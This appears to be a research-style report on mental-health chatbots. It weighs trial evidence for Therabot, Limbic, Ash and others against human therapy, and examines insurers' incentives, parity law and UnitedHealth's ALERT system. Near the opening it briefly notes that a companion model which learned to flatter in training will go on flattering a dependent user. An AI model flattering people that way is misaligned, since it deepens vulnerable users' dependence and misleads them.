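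Owning a copy of the model does not prevent dependence. A student who panics whenever her companion is offline might panic less with a copy that never goes offline, but she would have even less reason to learn to cope without it. She could also edit its instructions so that it never disagreed with her. Owning the copy does remove the company's financial reason to keep her talking, but a model that learned to flatter during training will still flatter her.

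#### The powers that openness removes

How many of the owner's four powers openness removes depends on who runs the model.

| Power of the owner | Open-weight model run by the user | Open-weight model in a company's app |
|---|---|---|
| To change behaviour | Removed | Remains; the user could rebuild the companion elsewhere |
| To end the system | Removed, as long as the user keeps a working copy | Remains for the app, but not for the model |
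| To keep conversations | Removed, if everything stays on the user's machine | Remains |
| To refuse inspection | Partly removed | Partly removed for the model, but not for the app |

Even a user who runs the model at home can inspect it only in part. Microsoft lists inspection among the things that open-weight models allow, and researchers can test a fixed copy as often as they like, knowing that nobody has altered it between experiments. But publishing the weights need not reveal what the developer trained the model on or which kinds of reply it rewarded. One supporter's proposal for GPT-4o asks OpenAI to release the finished model but lets it keep those details secret. Researchers could then measure how warmly GPT-4o responds to a lonely person, but they could not tell from the model alone whether OpenAI had intended that warmth.

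## Whether chatbots replace treatment, and how well they treat

Losing a chatbot is worse for someone who gave up a therapist for it than for someone who still has one. But it is hard to tell how often chatbots replace therapists, because that depends on what care people would otherwise have had, a counterfactual nobody can observe.

### One chatbot, three patients

Suppose that over three months depressed people's PHQ-9 scores fall by 3 points without care, 6 with a particular therapy chatbot and 8 with a therapist. These figures are invented to illustrate how one product can affect three patients differently.

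| Patient | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman whose clinic ends her sessions and gives her the app | Therapist: down 8 | Chatbot: down 6 | 2 points worse |
| A man who does his therapist's exercises in the app instead of on paper | Therapist: down 8 | Therapist and chatbot: down 8 | None |
| A student who can't afford a therapist | No care: down 3 | Chatbot: down 6 | 3 points better |

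The chatbot has replaced treatment only for the woman. She would lose nothing if it treated depression as well as her therapist did, so the quality of the treatment matters as much as the substitution. The man might benefit if he had been neglecting his paper exercises. Michael Heinz, a Dartmouth psychiatrist, describes this use in VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026): a patient leaves a session with the task of facing something they fear, and a chatbot guides them through it.

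With these figures, the chatbot would do more good than harm overall if it replaced therapists for fewer than three patients for every two people it reached who had no care. Its developers can reasonably argue that far more people have no care. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed Therabot with Heinz, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. He also says, "There is no replacement for in-person care". But the national shortage doesn't reduce the harm to the woman in the table, who had a therapist.

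Whether a chatbot replaces treatment can also change over time. Someone who uses one while waiting seven weeks for a first appointment gains some support. If she then feels slightly better and gives up the appointment, the chatbot has replaced her treatment.

### Therabot against a waiting list

Therabot is a language model fine-tuned on therapy dialogues curated by experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. According to The Mental Elf, a site that reviews mental health research, the researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted users every day, and for another four they could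 use it without prompts.

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot's users had average reductions of 51 percent in depressive symptoms, 31 percent in anxiety and 19 percent in concerns related to eating disorders. But people on the waiting list improved too. Among participants with depression, PHQ-9 scores fell by 7.9 points over eight weeks with Therabot and by 4.2 points without it, so about half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

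The remaining difference is substantial. The team reported effects of about 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations for depression and anxiety, which psychologists usually call large, and 0.6 to 0.8 for eating-disorder concerns.

Dartmouth College funded the trial, and the people who built Therabot ran it. The chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network, a group that campaigns for talking therapy, objected to this and to the use of a comparison group that was given no treatment, in a letter that MindSite News published as *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, nevertheless gave the trial the top evidence rating, "Excellent". These judgements are compatible because random assignment makes the trial good evidence that Therabot is better than waiting, but the trial did not test whether Therabot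 is as good as a therapist.

Other chatbots have done less well. In *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, Shroff (2026) reports a null result for a chatbot for women around the time of birth. A review found a modest reduction in depressive symptoms across trials of generative AI, but *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the trials were too weak to show whether the technology itself was responsible.

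### Limbic's ratings of competence

Limbic, which sells mental health software to health services, has compared its system directly with human therapists. The system puts a "cognitive layer" around an ordinary language model. The layer checks each message from the patient for signs of risk, estimates the patient's state of mind and gives the model narrow instructions for its reply. It then checks the draft before the patient receives it.

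In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 227 people to a single live session with a licensed therapist, a language model alone or the same model inside Limbic's cognitive layer. The participants had concerns such as low mood or worry and did not report being at risk of harming themselves. Twenty-two clinicians, who did not know who or what had conducted each session, scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which trainers use to judge how competently a person delivers cognitive behavioural therapy.

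*Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an analysis by the medical-device consultancy Innolitics, reports that the layered system averaged 4.5 and the bare models 3.2. The layered system also scored above the human therapists, and about three-quarters of its sessions passed a mark that only the top tenth of human sessions reached. The participants, however, rated the AI and the humans about equally.

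The study is strong evidence about therapeutic technique in written conversation. The clinicians did not know whose work they were judging, and the layer brought four different language models to a similar standard, so the result does not depend on one model. But The Hemingway Report's *#86*, a newsletter issue about the study, points out that the treatment was text-based. That format puts therapists who normally work face to face at a disadvantage language models don't have, because the therapists can't hear a patient's voice falter. Limbic's employees also led the study, and the company stands to gain from the result.

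Chatbots may vary a good deal in competence. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes other research that scored chatbots on a scale for human therapists. Those chatbots showed plenty of empathy but struggled to adapt their techniques to the individual.

Rollwage and colleagues also examined 19,674 conversations from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in ordinary life. Over about ten weeks, 52 percent of those with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33 percent of those with less. The layer's technique may not explain this difference, because users largely determined their own exposure. The layer operates mostly in structured sessions, and people with the energy to complete several may have been more likely to recover anyway. Some users were also seeing a human therapist.

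### Limbic's app in group therapy

Limbic has also tested its app as an addition to human care. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, followed 244 patients in group therapy at five services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). All attended the same kind of clinician-led sessions. For the exercises between sessions, 150 used the app and 94 used worksheets.

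The app's users attended about two more sessions on average. Their dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower, and their recovery rate was 25 points higher. Patients counted as recovered if their scores were in the clinical range at the start but not at the end.

Most of the researchers worked for Limbic, and one worked for the organisation that ran the services. The bigger problem is that patients chose whether to use the app. Clinicians offered it at the first session, and a patient who doubted the therapy would have had little reason to install it. If they then quit, they would count as a dropout in the worksheet group. The researchers adjusted for symptoms, gender and sexual orientation, but they had no measure of motivation. They also found that patients who completed more exercises in the app attended more sessions, as one would expect if motivated patients do more of both.

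#### What happened when chance decided

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial by the same company. The trial randomly assigned 540 Americans with symptoms of anxiety or depression, none of them in therapy, to the Limbic app or to a digital workbook with the same exercises.

| Over six weeks | Limbic app | Digital workbook |
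|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 61 | 16 |
| Fall in anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Fall in depression (PHQ-9) | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |

People used the app far more but did not improve more as a result. McFadyen and colleagues had based their sample size on records of NHS patients who chose whether to use the app. In those records, app users' anxiety improved by 0.8 points more than non-users'. This advantage did not appear when the researchers assigned the app at random.

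The trial's participants had milder symptoms than the NHS patients and no therapist, so the trial does not refute the NHS results. The app might still help patients keep attending a group. But a health service that judged the app by how often people opened it would have greatly overestimated its benefit.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that anxiety fell more among people who chose to use the app's guided sessions. They present this as a hypothesis to test, because these people were also self-selected.

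### Ash without a comparison group

Ash is a therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI, which has raised $93 million. For up to a year, Hull, Zhang and colleagues followed 299 American adults who used Ash and had at least moderate depression or anxiety (*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, 2025). After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, and the improvement lasted.

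Slingshot and the US National Institutes of Health helped fund the work. Three of the five researchers were current or former Slingshot employees, a fourth held shares as an adviser, and the fifth had a research grant from the company.

Everyone in the study used Ash, so nobody knows how they would have done without it. STAT called the study "unlikely to convince skeptics", as quoted by ClearHealthCosts, a news site about health prices. According to The Hemingway Report's *#78*, 23.9 percent of the participants were also in psychotherapy and 36.4 percent were taking psychiatric medication. Either treatment could explain some of the improvement.

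Hull and colleagues reply that the improvement exceeded the 16 percent typical of control groups in therapy trials. If the 0.93 is measured in standard deviations of the starting depression scores, it amounts to about 4.6 points on the PHQ-9. But depressed people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial, also recruited through Meta advertisements, improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks without a chatbot. This shows how little an improvement means without a comparison group from the same population, though it does not prove that Ash is useless, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

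The averages also obscure differences between participants, of whom Hull and colleagues classed 57 percent as non-responders, 37 percent as improving and 6 percent as improving rapidly. The analysis included only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so it omits those who tried Ash and left immediately. Only 35 percent used Ash at all in the second half of the year.

The safety results are encouraging but have similar limits. Ash's software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians agreed that it had directed all of those users to appropriate help. A check of 1,200 randomly chosen sessions found no missed crises. But even if the software had missed a crisis in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, or seven or eight across the study, there was about a 30 percent chance that the check would have found none. The study also excluded people with active suicidal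 thoughts or psychosis.

### Why these results do not show equality with a therapist

A chatbot and a therapist can both help more than a waiting list even if one helps much more than the other. Comparing their results across separate trials does not reliably show which works better, because the participants and waiting lists differ. Trials can also measure response differently. Habicht and colleagues cite an analysis of 409 trials in which 58 percent of patients did not respond to cognitive behavioural therapy, almost the same as Ash's 57 percent. But the two percentages measure different things, because trials of human therapy usually count patients as responding if their symptoms fall by a set amount, whereas Hull and colleagues used a statistical model to sort people by the pattern of their progress.

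Many patients do not get better with a human therapist, so a chatbot would not need to cure everyone to be as good as one.

Clinicians can judge from a good transcript whether the therapist asked sensible questions and explained an exercise clearly, but not whether the patient did the exercise or later felt better. A single session also tests almost none of the skills needed over a full course of therapy, which usually takes weeks or months. The therapist has to remember what the patient avoided talking about in earlier sessions, change the plan when an exercise fails, and notice when the patient stops turning up.

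A small trial can miss a real difference between treatments, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not show that they work equally well. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a chatbot is meaningfully worse than another treatment. Researchers first decide how much worse it could be before the difference matters, perhaps 2 points on the PHQ-9. They then recruit enough participants to rule out a larger gap.

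Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes the closest thing to a direct test of substitution, a trial that randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to one of six groups. Most of the groups took a nine-week online course. In four of those groups, participants received weekly written feedback on their homework from either an AI or a human therapist, and the researchers deliberately told half of these participants the wrong source.

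In the trial, scores on a social anxiety questionnaire fell from around 40 to about 28 with AI feedback and about 26 with human feedback. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Three-quarters of the participants had expected a human to help more. Some who received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well.

This is good evidence that an AI can take over one of a therapist's tasks. But the course came from a self-help book, and a psychologist checked every AI message before it was sent, though none needed changing. The study's leader, Per Carlbring, says it did not show that AI can replace psychologists. His team plans a larger trial to test whether the two kinds of feedback are equivalent.

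### Evidence on displacement

RAND's survey of young Americans suggests that some people use chatbots in addition to human care, but surveys like it can't show how many would have seen a therapist if they hadn't had a chatbot. About three-quarters of the participants in the Ash study were not in psychotherapy. Some may never have considered it, and others may have downloaded Ash instead of looking for a therapist. Asking them would help, although people are not very good at saying what they would have done.

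For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. They asked eight of them to keep a diary for four weeks, and held focus groups and final interviews with some participants.

For most of these people, the chatbot filled gaps in their existing support, such as when a therapist was unavailable or a worry seemed too small to bother a friend with. Several had stopped therapy because of obstacles such as cost. One could not afford $200 a session or even a reduced rate from BetterHelp, an online therapy company, so the chatbot did not displace a therapist for this person. Another participant said she wished she had a person to talk to and would not wish her position on anybody.

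People who turn to a chatbot because they can't get therapy can become less willing to see a therapist later. One man who had given up therapy because of its cost came to use a chatbot for hours at a time, and noticed something like withdrawal when he cut back. He said that a therapist would label a problem and offer two or three quick fixes, while the chatbot talked him through his emotions. He might not want to return to therapy even if it became affordable, and the chatbot would then begin to replace human care.

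Using a chatbot alongside a therapist can also go badly. One woman said that a chatbot's constant questions made her "spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist then resolved the problem.

Vecchione and colleagues argue that chatbots can gradually displace therapy and friendships. They base this claim more on other research than on their own participants, most of whom described lacking care rather than withdrawing from it. The study is too small to show how common either pattern is. Because the researchers recruited people who already used chatbots every week, they would also have missed anyone who tried one and went back to a therapist.

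Clinicians worry most about a form of displacement that users may not notice. If a clinic adopts a chatbot and does not replace a therapist who retires, appointments become scarcer even though no patient has chosen software over a person. Patients would notice the shortage, but the connection to the chatbot would show only in the clinic's staffing records.

Slingshot has begun to study how Ash's users use other health care. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compared active users with people who had registered but were not active. The active users reported better mental and physical health and better results on urgent care use. The researchers say they can't infer causes from this, because people chose whether to be active and answered only once. They recommend following people over time through insurance claims, which would also show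 whether users went on to see a therapist.

### The trial that would settle the matter

To find out whether a chatbot treats people as well as a therapist, researchers would randomly assign patients seeking therapy to either the chatbot or a normal course of perhaps sixteen sessions with a therapist. Assessors who did not know each patient's treatment would measure symptoms at the end of the course, and again after six months and a year. They should measure dependence separately, since the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, does not detect it.

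Such a trial would need about 500 people, fewer than Limbic recruited for its workbook trial. If individual improvements vary about as much as they did in the Therabot trial, about 190 people per group would give a 90 percent chance of ruling out a gap of more than 2 points on the PHQ-9, provided the two treatments are equally effective. The total of 500 allows for a quarter of the participants to drop out. At $200 a session, therapy for half of the 500 would cost about $800,000, less than 1 percent of what Slingshot has raised.

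The trial should include people with severe depression and report their results separately, since a good average in mild cases could hide poor results in severe ones. Limbic and Slingshot both excluded people at risk of suicide from their studies, and Limbic's service for Medicare patients excludes them too. Leaving suicidal patients alone with an unproven chatbot would be wrong, but clinicians could monitor them closely and take over when necessary. The researchers would count each takeover as evidence of what the chatbot can't do by itself.

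Researchers would also need to record what care people used afterwards, including therapy, medication, emergency visits and hospital stays. Fewer therapist visits could mean patients had recovered or had given up seeking help. Comparing the records with the symptom scores would distinguish the two.

This trial could not show whether chatbots replace therapy, because everyone in it would already have agreed to accept whichever treatment they were randomly assigned. To find out, researchers could offer a chatbot to a random half of the people on a clinic's waiting list and count how many in each half still took up a therapist's appointment when one became free. To detect effects on staffing, they would have to randomise whole clinics and track each one's hours of human therapy for several years.

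## Why private insurers might offer chatbots instead of therapists

Health insurers influence whether a patient uses a chatbot or sees a therapist, because they decide which treatments to pay for and how many clinicians to include in their networks. In a 2023 article for KFF Health News, the physician and journalist Elisabeth Rosenthal warned that insurers might be tempted to offer apps and chatbots to satisfy the parity rule. That would be cheap and simple, whereas recruiting therapists is hard, especially since many think insurance pays too little and refuse to accept it. Rosenthal called it "woefully premature" for insurers to claim that access to an app came anywhere near parity.

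She was making a prediction, and she named no insurer that had done this. The prediction depends on five claims:

1. Insurers gain when they spend less on care.
2. Chatbots cost insurers less than clinicians do.
3. Regulators let insurers count chatbots as access to care.
4. Members accept a chatbot or can't find anything else.
5. Some members get worse treatment as a result.

### How much of a saving the insurer keeps

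US law limits how much an insurer can keep of the money it saves by paying for fewer therapy sessions. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums on care and on improving its quality. The minimum is 80 percent in plans for individuals and small employers and 85 percent in plans for large employers. An insurer that spends less must refund the shortfall to its customers.

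Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums from large employers and spends $85 million on care. If it replaces $2 million of therapy with a chatbot that costs almost nothing, it has to refund the $2 million. It may also have to lower its premiums. With care costing $83 million, it could charge at most about $97.6 million without owing refunds, so the most it could keep for administration and profit would fall from $15 million to $14.6 million.

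This insurer has little reason to replace therapists. An insurer that spends $88 million has more reason, because it can cut $3 million before it owes any refund. Lower costs can also help an insurer charge less than its rivals and win customers.

The incentive is often stronger in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. States often pay private insurers a fixed amount for each Medicaid member, however much care that person uses. The investigative newsroom ProPublica (2024) reports that the insurers can typically keep some or all of what they don't spend.

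The spending rule also constrains a company much less when it owns both the insurer and the clinic. UnitedHealth Group owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and Truthdig's *AI's Threat to Mental Health Care* points out that its subsidiary Optum gives it a stake in providing care. If the insurer paid an Optum clinic $2 million for therapy that cost the clinic $1.8 million to provide, the insurer would count the full $2 million as spending on care, and the group would keep $200,000. If a chatbot let the clinic fulfil the same contract for $800,000, the group would keep $1.2 million and owe no refund. These figures are invented and assume that the insurer keeps paying the old price, but they show how an owner of both businesses could keep savings that an insurer that owns no clinics would have to return.

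#### Plans that employers fund themselves

Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer such as Aetna to run the plan for a fee. The spending rule doesn't apply to these plans, and any savings on therapy go first to the employer. The insurer gains only indirectly, by selling the employer an extra service or keeping its business through low costs.

The employer also loses money if the cheaper treatment fails, because workers with untreated depression tend to be less productive and may leave. The workers' health suffers, and they pay higher contributions if the plan's costs rise. An employer therefore has more reason than an insurer to care whether a chatbot works, although it may know less about how to judge one.

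Buying a chatbot doesn't transfer the legal risk to its maker. The benefits consultancy Mercer reminds employers that the health plan or insurance carrier is responsible for mental health parity, and reports that this surprised some of them. Employers complain that they can be liable for problems with clinicians they don't control (Bettelheim, 2026, *Trump administration takes on mental health parity*).

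### UnitedHealth's algorithm for limiting therapy

The clearest evidence that an insurer has tried to save money on therapy is United's use of a system called ALERT. The system was originally meant to identify patients at risk of suicide or substance use. After the 2008 parity law stopped insurers from capping the number of sessions, United began using ALERT to find patients it thought were getting too much therapy.

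At one point, ALERT used more than 50 algorithms to search insurance claims and clinical data, and it flagged up to 15 percent of patients in outpatient care. It could flag a patient for having more than 20 sessions in six months, or two sessions a week for six weeks. An employee known as a care advocate then phoned the therapist and questioned the treatment. If the therapist's answers didn't satisfy the advocate, the case went to a psychologist, who could stop the coverage after a review that usually lasted less than 12 minutes.

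New York's attorney general and the US Department of Labor found that United had denied $8 million in claims for more than 34,000 therapy sessions in New York between 2013 and 2020. According to the regulators' court filings, United calculated that it saved about $330 per member each time it used the system. ProPublica reports that some patients ended up in hospital after losing therapy, but the regulators did not specifically address whether the denials met medical guidelines.

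United denied the allegations but settled in 2021, agreeing to pay more than $4 million and to stop using ALERT to limit or deny care in the plans these regulators oversaw. ProPublica later obtained internal documents about a similar programme, which flagged patients with more than 30 sessions in eight months. The company estimated that managing such "outliers" would contribute to savings of up to $52 million. Optum replied that it had discontinued ALERT, that the new programme was separate and lawful, and that one type of review was voluntary and did not lead to denials.

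United's newer programme covered people on Medicaid and workers in fully insured plans, where the spending rule applies, so the rule evidently doesn't remove the incentive to limit therapy. Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that United offered patients a chatbot in place of the sessions it cut. But a chatbot could make similar cuts easier to defend, since the insurer could say that the patient still had some support.

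### What digital tools save

The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Virtual Solutions for Depression and Anxiety* (2025) is an independent review of costs. The institute belongs to a foundation and takes no outside money. It examined 15 products and 130 research articles, and modelled how three types of product would affect a commercial payer's spending within a year.

| Type of product | Estimated price | Fall in depression (PHQ-9) | Yearly change in health spending per million members |
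|---|---|---|---|
| Self-guided lessons and exercises | $2 per member per month | 6.9 points, or 3.9 more than comparison groups | Down $3.6 million |
| Prescription app, used alongside usual care | $280 per course | Larger than with usual care alone | Down $8.7 million |
| Digital content combined with human clinicians | $6 per member per month, plus about $792 a year in therapy for each active user | 7.7 points | Up $25.2 million |

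The 6.9- and 7.7-point falls apply to people who were not otherwise in therapy. Self-guided products helped people less if they were already receiving usual care.

As a rough estimate from these figures, a payer that chose self-guided content over a product with clinicians would save about $28.8 million a year per million members, and the average improvement in depression would appear only 0.8 points smaller. But that difference is unreliable because most of the findings for products with clinicians came from studies without comparison groups, and the two types of product may have attracted different patients.

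The saving from self-guided products is also small. At a price of $2, a net saving of $0.30 a month implies that better health avoids about $2.30 of other spending. The saving would disappear if the health benefit were worth 13 percent less than modeled. The institute notes that the studies typically followed people for only 6 to 12 weeks.

In the model, most of this saving comes from improvements in members' health, not from replacing therapists. But the institute does favour replacing some therapy. It recommends that employers and insurers steer people with milder symptoms towards cheap digital content "to avoid overuse of therapy services", and says that prescription apps could save more if patients who used them needed fewer or shorter courses of therapy.

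Steering people with mild symptoms to chatbots can be sensible, because someone with mild anxiety may need only a few exercises and therapists' time is scarce. But the institute recommends this while also listing outcomes for people with mild symptoms among the subjects that need more research.

The products were mostly libraries of lessons and activities, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that generates each reply. A chatbot may also need clinicians on call for emergencies, which would add to its cost. The saving also depends on how the company charges. If it charges $2 a month for every member and only 5 in 100 use the product, the payer spends $480 a year per user, the price of four therapy sessions at an assumed $120 each. A chatbot is still likely to be cheaper than a full course of therapy, but a payer can lose much of the saving by paying for members who never use it.

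### Whether a chatbot can count as access to care

The parity rule comes from the Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act of 2008, which covers insurers and employers' plans. It restricts easily seen limits, such as a higher charge for each visit or a cap on sessions, as well as less visible ones, such as requiring approval before treatment or using stricter criteria to decide which clinicians may join the network.

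The Act requires a comparison between mental and physical health care, so an insurer that offered human doctors for back pain and only a chatbot for depression would have to justify the difference. It sets no minimum number of therapists. Network adequacy standards address numbers more directly. *Improving Accountability for Behavioral Health Care Access*, a paper from NCQA, which accredits health plans, describes them as requiring enough clinicians and facilities for members to have reasonable access to care.

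A chatbot would not meet at least one such standard, because software can't hold the required licences. California's managed care regulator, the DMHC, introduced a measure for 2026 that defines a counselling professional as a psychologist or a licensed social worker, family therapist or clinical counsellor in the insurer's network.

Technology companies would like broader definitions. Behavioral Health Tech's *The Parity Proposed Rule Change May Catastrophically Impact Virtual Behavioral Health Companies*, an industry opinion piece, objected that an earlier federal proposal did not count "tele-behavioral technologies" as part of an insurer's network. The objection is stronger for video therapy, where a licensed person treats the patient remotely, than it would be for a chatbot. If regulators accepted it for both, Rosenthal's prediction would be much more likely to come true.

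#### The parity rule that the government won't enforce

A 2024 federal rule would have made it harder for insurers to hide a shortage of therapists in their networks. It required plans to evaluate their networks and payment rates regularly, and gave significant weight to results, such as how often members had to go outside the network for care. An insurer with an excellent app but few available therapists could have done badly on this measure even if it looked adequate on paper.

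An employers' group challenged the rule in court. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule until 18 months after a final decision in the case, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The 2013 rules still apply, and plans must still analyse whether their less visible limits on mental health care are comparable to those on other care.

In March 2026 the government told the court that it would stop defending the 2024 rule and propose a new one by the end of the year. *Parity and… Building a Better Behavioral Health System* (Stollings, 2026), written for a trade group of payers, reported in October that three federal departments were still developing the proposal. Whether insurers offer chatbots instead of therapists will depend more on whether the new rule gives weight to results than on whether it mentions chatbots.

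States can go further. Volk and Harden-Stein report in *Behavioral Health Parity Takes Step Backward Under Trump Administration* that Washington State wrote the 2024 rule into its own law, while Arizona paused work on similar standards. An insurers' association has sued California over regulations that incorporate the rule.

Whether a chatbot formally counts as access to care matters less when enforcement is weak. An insurer with too few therapists doesn't need an app to count toward network requirements if nobody checks its network. The Kennedy Forum (2026), a mental health advocacy group, argues in its network adequacy guide that regulators too often assess networks only as they appear in writing.

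Federal regulators still do some checking. In guidance issued in September 2026, the Department of Labor listed network adequacy among its priorities. In February, the department announced a settlement with Kaiser, a Californian insurer that also employs clinicians, over access to mental health care. CRC Benefits reports that Kaiser agreed to reimburse Californian members and clinicians at least $28.3 million, pay a $2.8 million penalty, and correct problems with its network and appointment waiting times. An insurer that risks a similar settlement would be unwise to rely on a chatbot to satisfy the regulator.

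### What Cigna, Aetna and Talkspace offer

Insurers already offer members digital mental health support, but the leading examples vary widely in how automated they are. Cigna (2025) announced that its members would get a version of Headspace, a meditation and mental health app, from January 2026. More than 7 million people would have free access through their employers. The version Cigna described includes prepared content and a way to find clinicians in its network. Headspace also has an AI companion, Ebb, but Cigna did not say whether members would get it.

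Licensed clinicians staff the service that Aetna announced in 2026, though it might sound like a chatbot because members can type to it and received a response in 13 seconds on average during the initial launch. The clinicians use a method designed to help within a single session, make a plan for the member and arrange further appointments. If a member who needs a full course of therapy gets one session and no follow-up, Aetna can therefore offer less therapy without replacing clinicians.

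Talkspace, an online therapy company, comes closest to what Rosenthal described. It introduced a chatbot called Tee in June 2026, after building its own language model from anonymised records of patients who had agreed to share them. Its chief executive, Jon Cohen, told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Tee is not a clinician and doesn't provide therapy or diagnoses.

| Service | What software does | What people do | Who pays |
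|---|---|---|---|
| Headspace for Cigna | Provides meditations, sleep audio and exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy | Clinicians in Cigna's network treat members who need more help | Employers |
| Aetna Mental Health On Demand | AI takes notes and handles administration; in a related service, predictive tools flag members at risk of a hospital stay | Licensed clinicians hold every conversation, by chat, phone or video | Employers that fund their own plans, from January 2027 |
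| Talkspace's Tee | AI holds the conversation and flags signs of danger | A clinician reviews flagged conversations and decides whether to step in | Users, at $19.99 a month after a free week |

Insurers don't yet pay for Tee. Cohen says Talkspace has begun talking to them, but he expects them to "wait and see what the results are". He also hopes employers will offer Tee as a less expensive form of support. A year's subscription costs about $240, little more than the $200 that one person interviewed by Vecchione and colleagues would have had to pay for a single therapy session. Medicare has gone further than these private insurers and already has its own payment model for AI-led treatment.

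Talkspace has reasons both to promote Tee and to protect its revenue from therapy. Insurers paid for 459,700 Talkspace sessions in the last quarter of 2025, and that business drove much of the company's growth. If Tee replaced those sessions at $19.99 a month, Talkspace could lose revenue. It would gain more if Tee attracted people who had never seen a therapist and then referred some of them to one.

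### Shortages and the insurers' case

Insurers can argue that the realistic alternative to a digital tool is often no care. Bettelheim reports that 154 million Americans live in areas without enough mental health professionals, and that more than half of adults with a mental illness say they have not received treatment. An app can help these people immediately, while raising therapists' pay would take years to produce new psychologists because they must first be trained.

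A second argument is that early help prevents worse illness. Headspace's chief executive, Tom Pickett, says that people who act early are less likely to need intensive and expensive treatment later. The Peterson institute's estimate that self-guided tools can lower total spending within a year partly supports this. Headspace's own evidence is less convincing. Cigna's announcement cites a 37 percent reduction in users' anxiety after eight weeks but doesn't compare them with people who did not use the app.

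Insurers may also have a weak incentive to prevent illness over the longer term, because someone who gets help at 30 may have a different insurer at 35, and that insurer would get the savings. Employers whose workers stay for many years have more to gain from prevention.

A larger problem with the shortage argument is that insurers partly decide how many therapists their members can see. The Kennedy Forum's *New insurer data reveals significant gaps to in-network mental health care* (2026) introduced the Mental Health Parity Index, which uses data from the four largest commercial insurers. The index shows possible gaps in access to in-network mental health care, relative to physical health care, in 43 states and 7 in 10 counties.

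The index also compares insurers' payments with Medicare's rates, to account for price differences between services such as an hour of therapy and a hospital scan. Relative to those rates, the four insurers paid less for outpatient mental health care than for outpatient physical care in every state. The average national gap ranged from 16 to 59 percent, depending on the insurer.

The index doesn't prove that any insurer broke the law. The Kennedy Forum calls the gaps potential disparities, and some insurers met or exceeded parity in particular states or counties. The American Medical Association, one of the Forum's partners, represents doctors, some of whom would benefit from higher payments. But the data came from the insurers, and low pay fits Rosenthal's explanation of why therapists refuse insurance.

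Higher pay would probably bring some of those therapists back. It would not immediately increase the total number of therapists, so patients who now pay privately might find it harder to get an appointment, but people who can't afford private care would find it easier. An insurer that pays too little to attract therapists is partly responsible for the shortage, so it can't fairly cite the whole shortage as its reason for offering an app.

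Members' acceptance of a chatbot is hard to interpret when they can't find a therapist who takes their insurance. A woman who calls six therapists, finds that none will take her insurance and then opens a free app has accepted the app in some sense. But her use of it is weak evidence of what she would have chosen if two of the six had taken it.

### Whether an insurer has denied human care because of a chatbot

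No evidence shows that an insurer has denied a member human care because a chatbot was available. United used an algorithm to limit therapy, and Cigna gives members an app, but neither case links limits on care to a chatbot.

The closest claim to an insurer offering chatbots instead of therapists comes from Brianna Reinhold, a counsellor who runs three therapy centres in Arizona. She told Truthdig that Blue Cross Blue Shield had tightened its billing rules, audited her practice and demanded the return of $298,000. She also said that Blue Cross had written to some of her clients, pointing them to its own online platform for AI mental health support, with the usual charge waived for three sessions.

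If Reinhold is right, the insurer was making human therapy harder to provide while making an alternative free. The letters would show that Blue Cross promoted the service, but a client could still have had coverage for a therapist. Truthdig published neither a letter nor a reply from Blue Cross. Given the mention of "sessions," the service might also involve human clinicians who use AI, as Aetna's does. The wording of the letters and a description of the platform would resolve much of this uncertainty.

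Kaiser's workers have raised a related fear. In NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026), a striking employee described the dispute as partly about the loss of licensed staff who assess patients when they first seek help. Kaiser replied that its AI does not replace clinical expertise. It was evaluating Limbic's software to help members access care but had not started using it. An American Psychological Association official told NPR that she had not yet seen AI replace any jobs in mental health care.

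Whether members would be worse off depends on what the chatbot replaced. Someone with severe depression who lost a good therapist would be most at risk, because no trial has shown that a chatbot can match a full course of human therapy.

The strongest proof that an insurer was replacing therapists with chatbots would be a letter refusing therapy because the member had access to an app. A written rule that members must try a chatbot before seeing a therapist would be almost as strong. Insurers already use such "fail-first" rules for drugs, but they would have to show that a rule for therapy was no stricter than those they apply to physical care.

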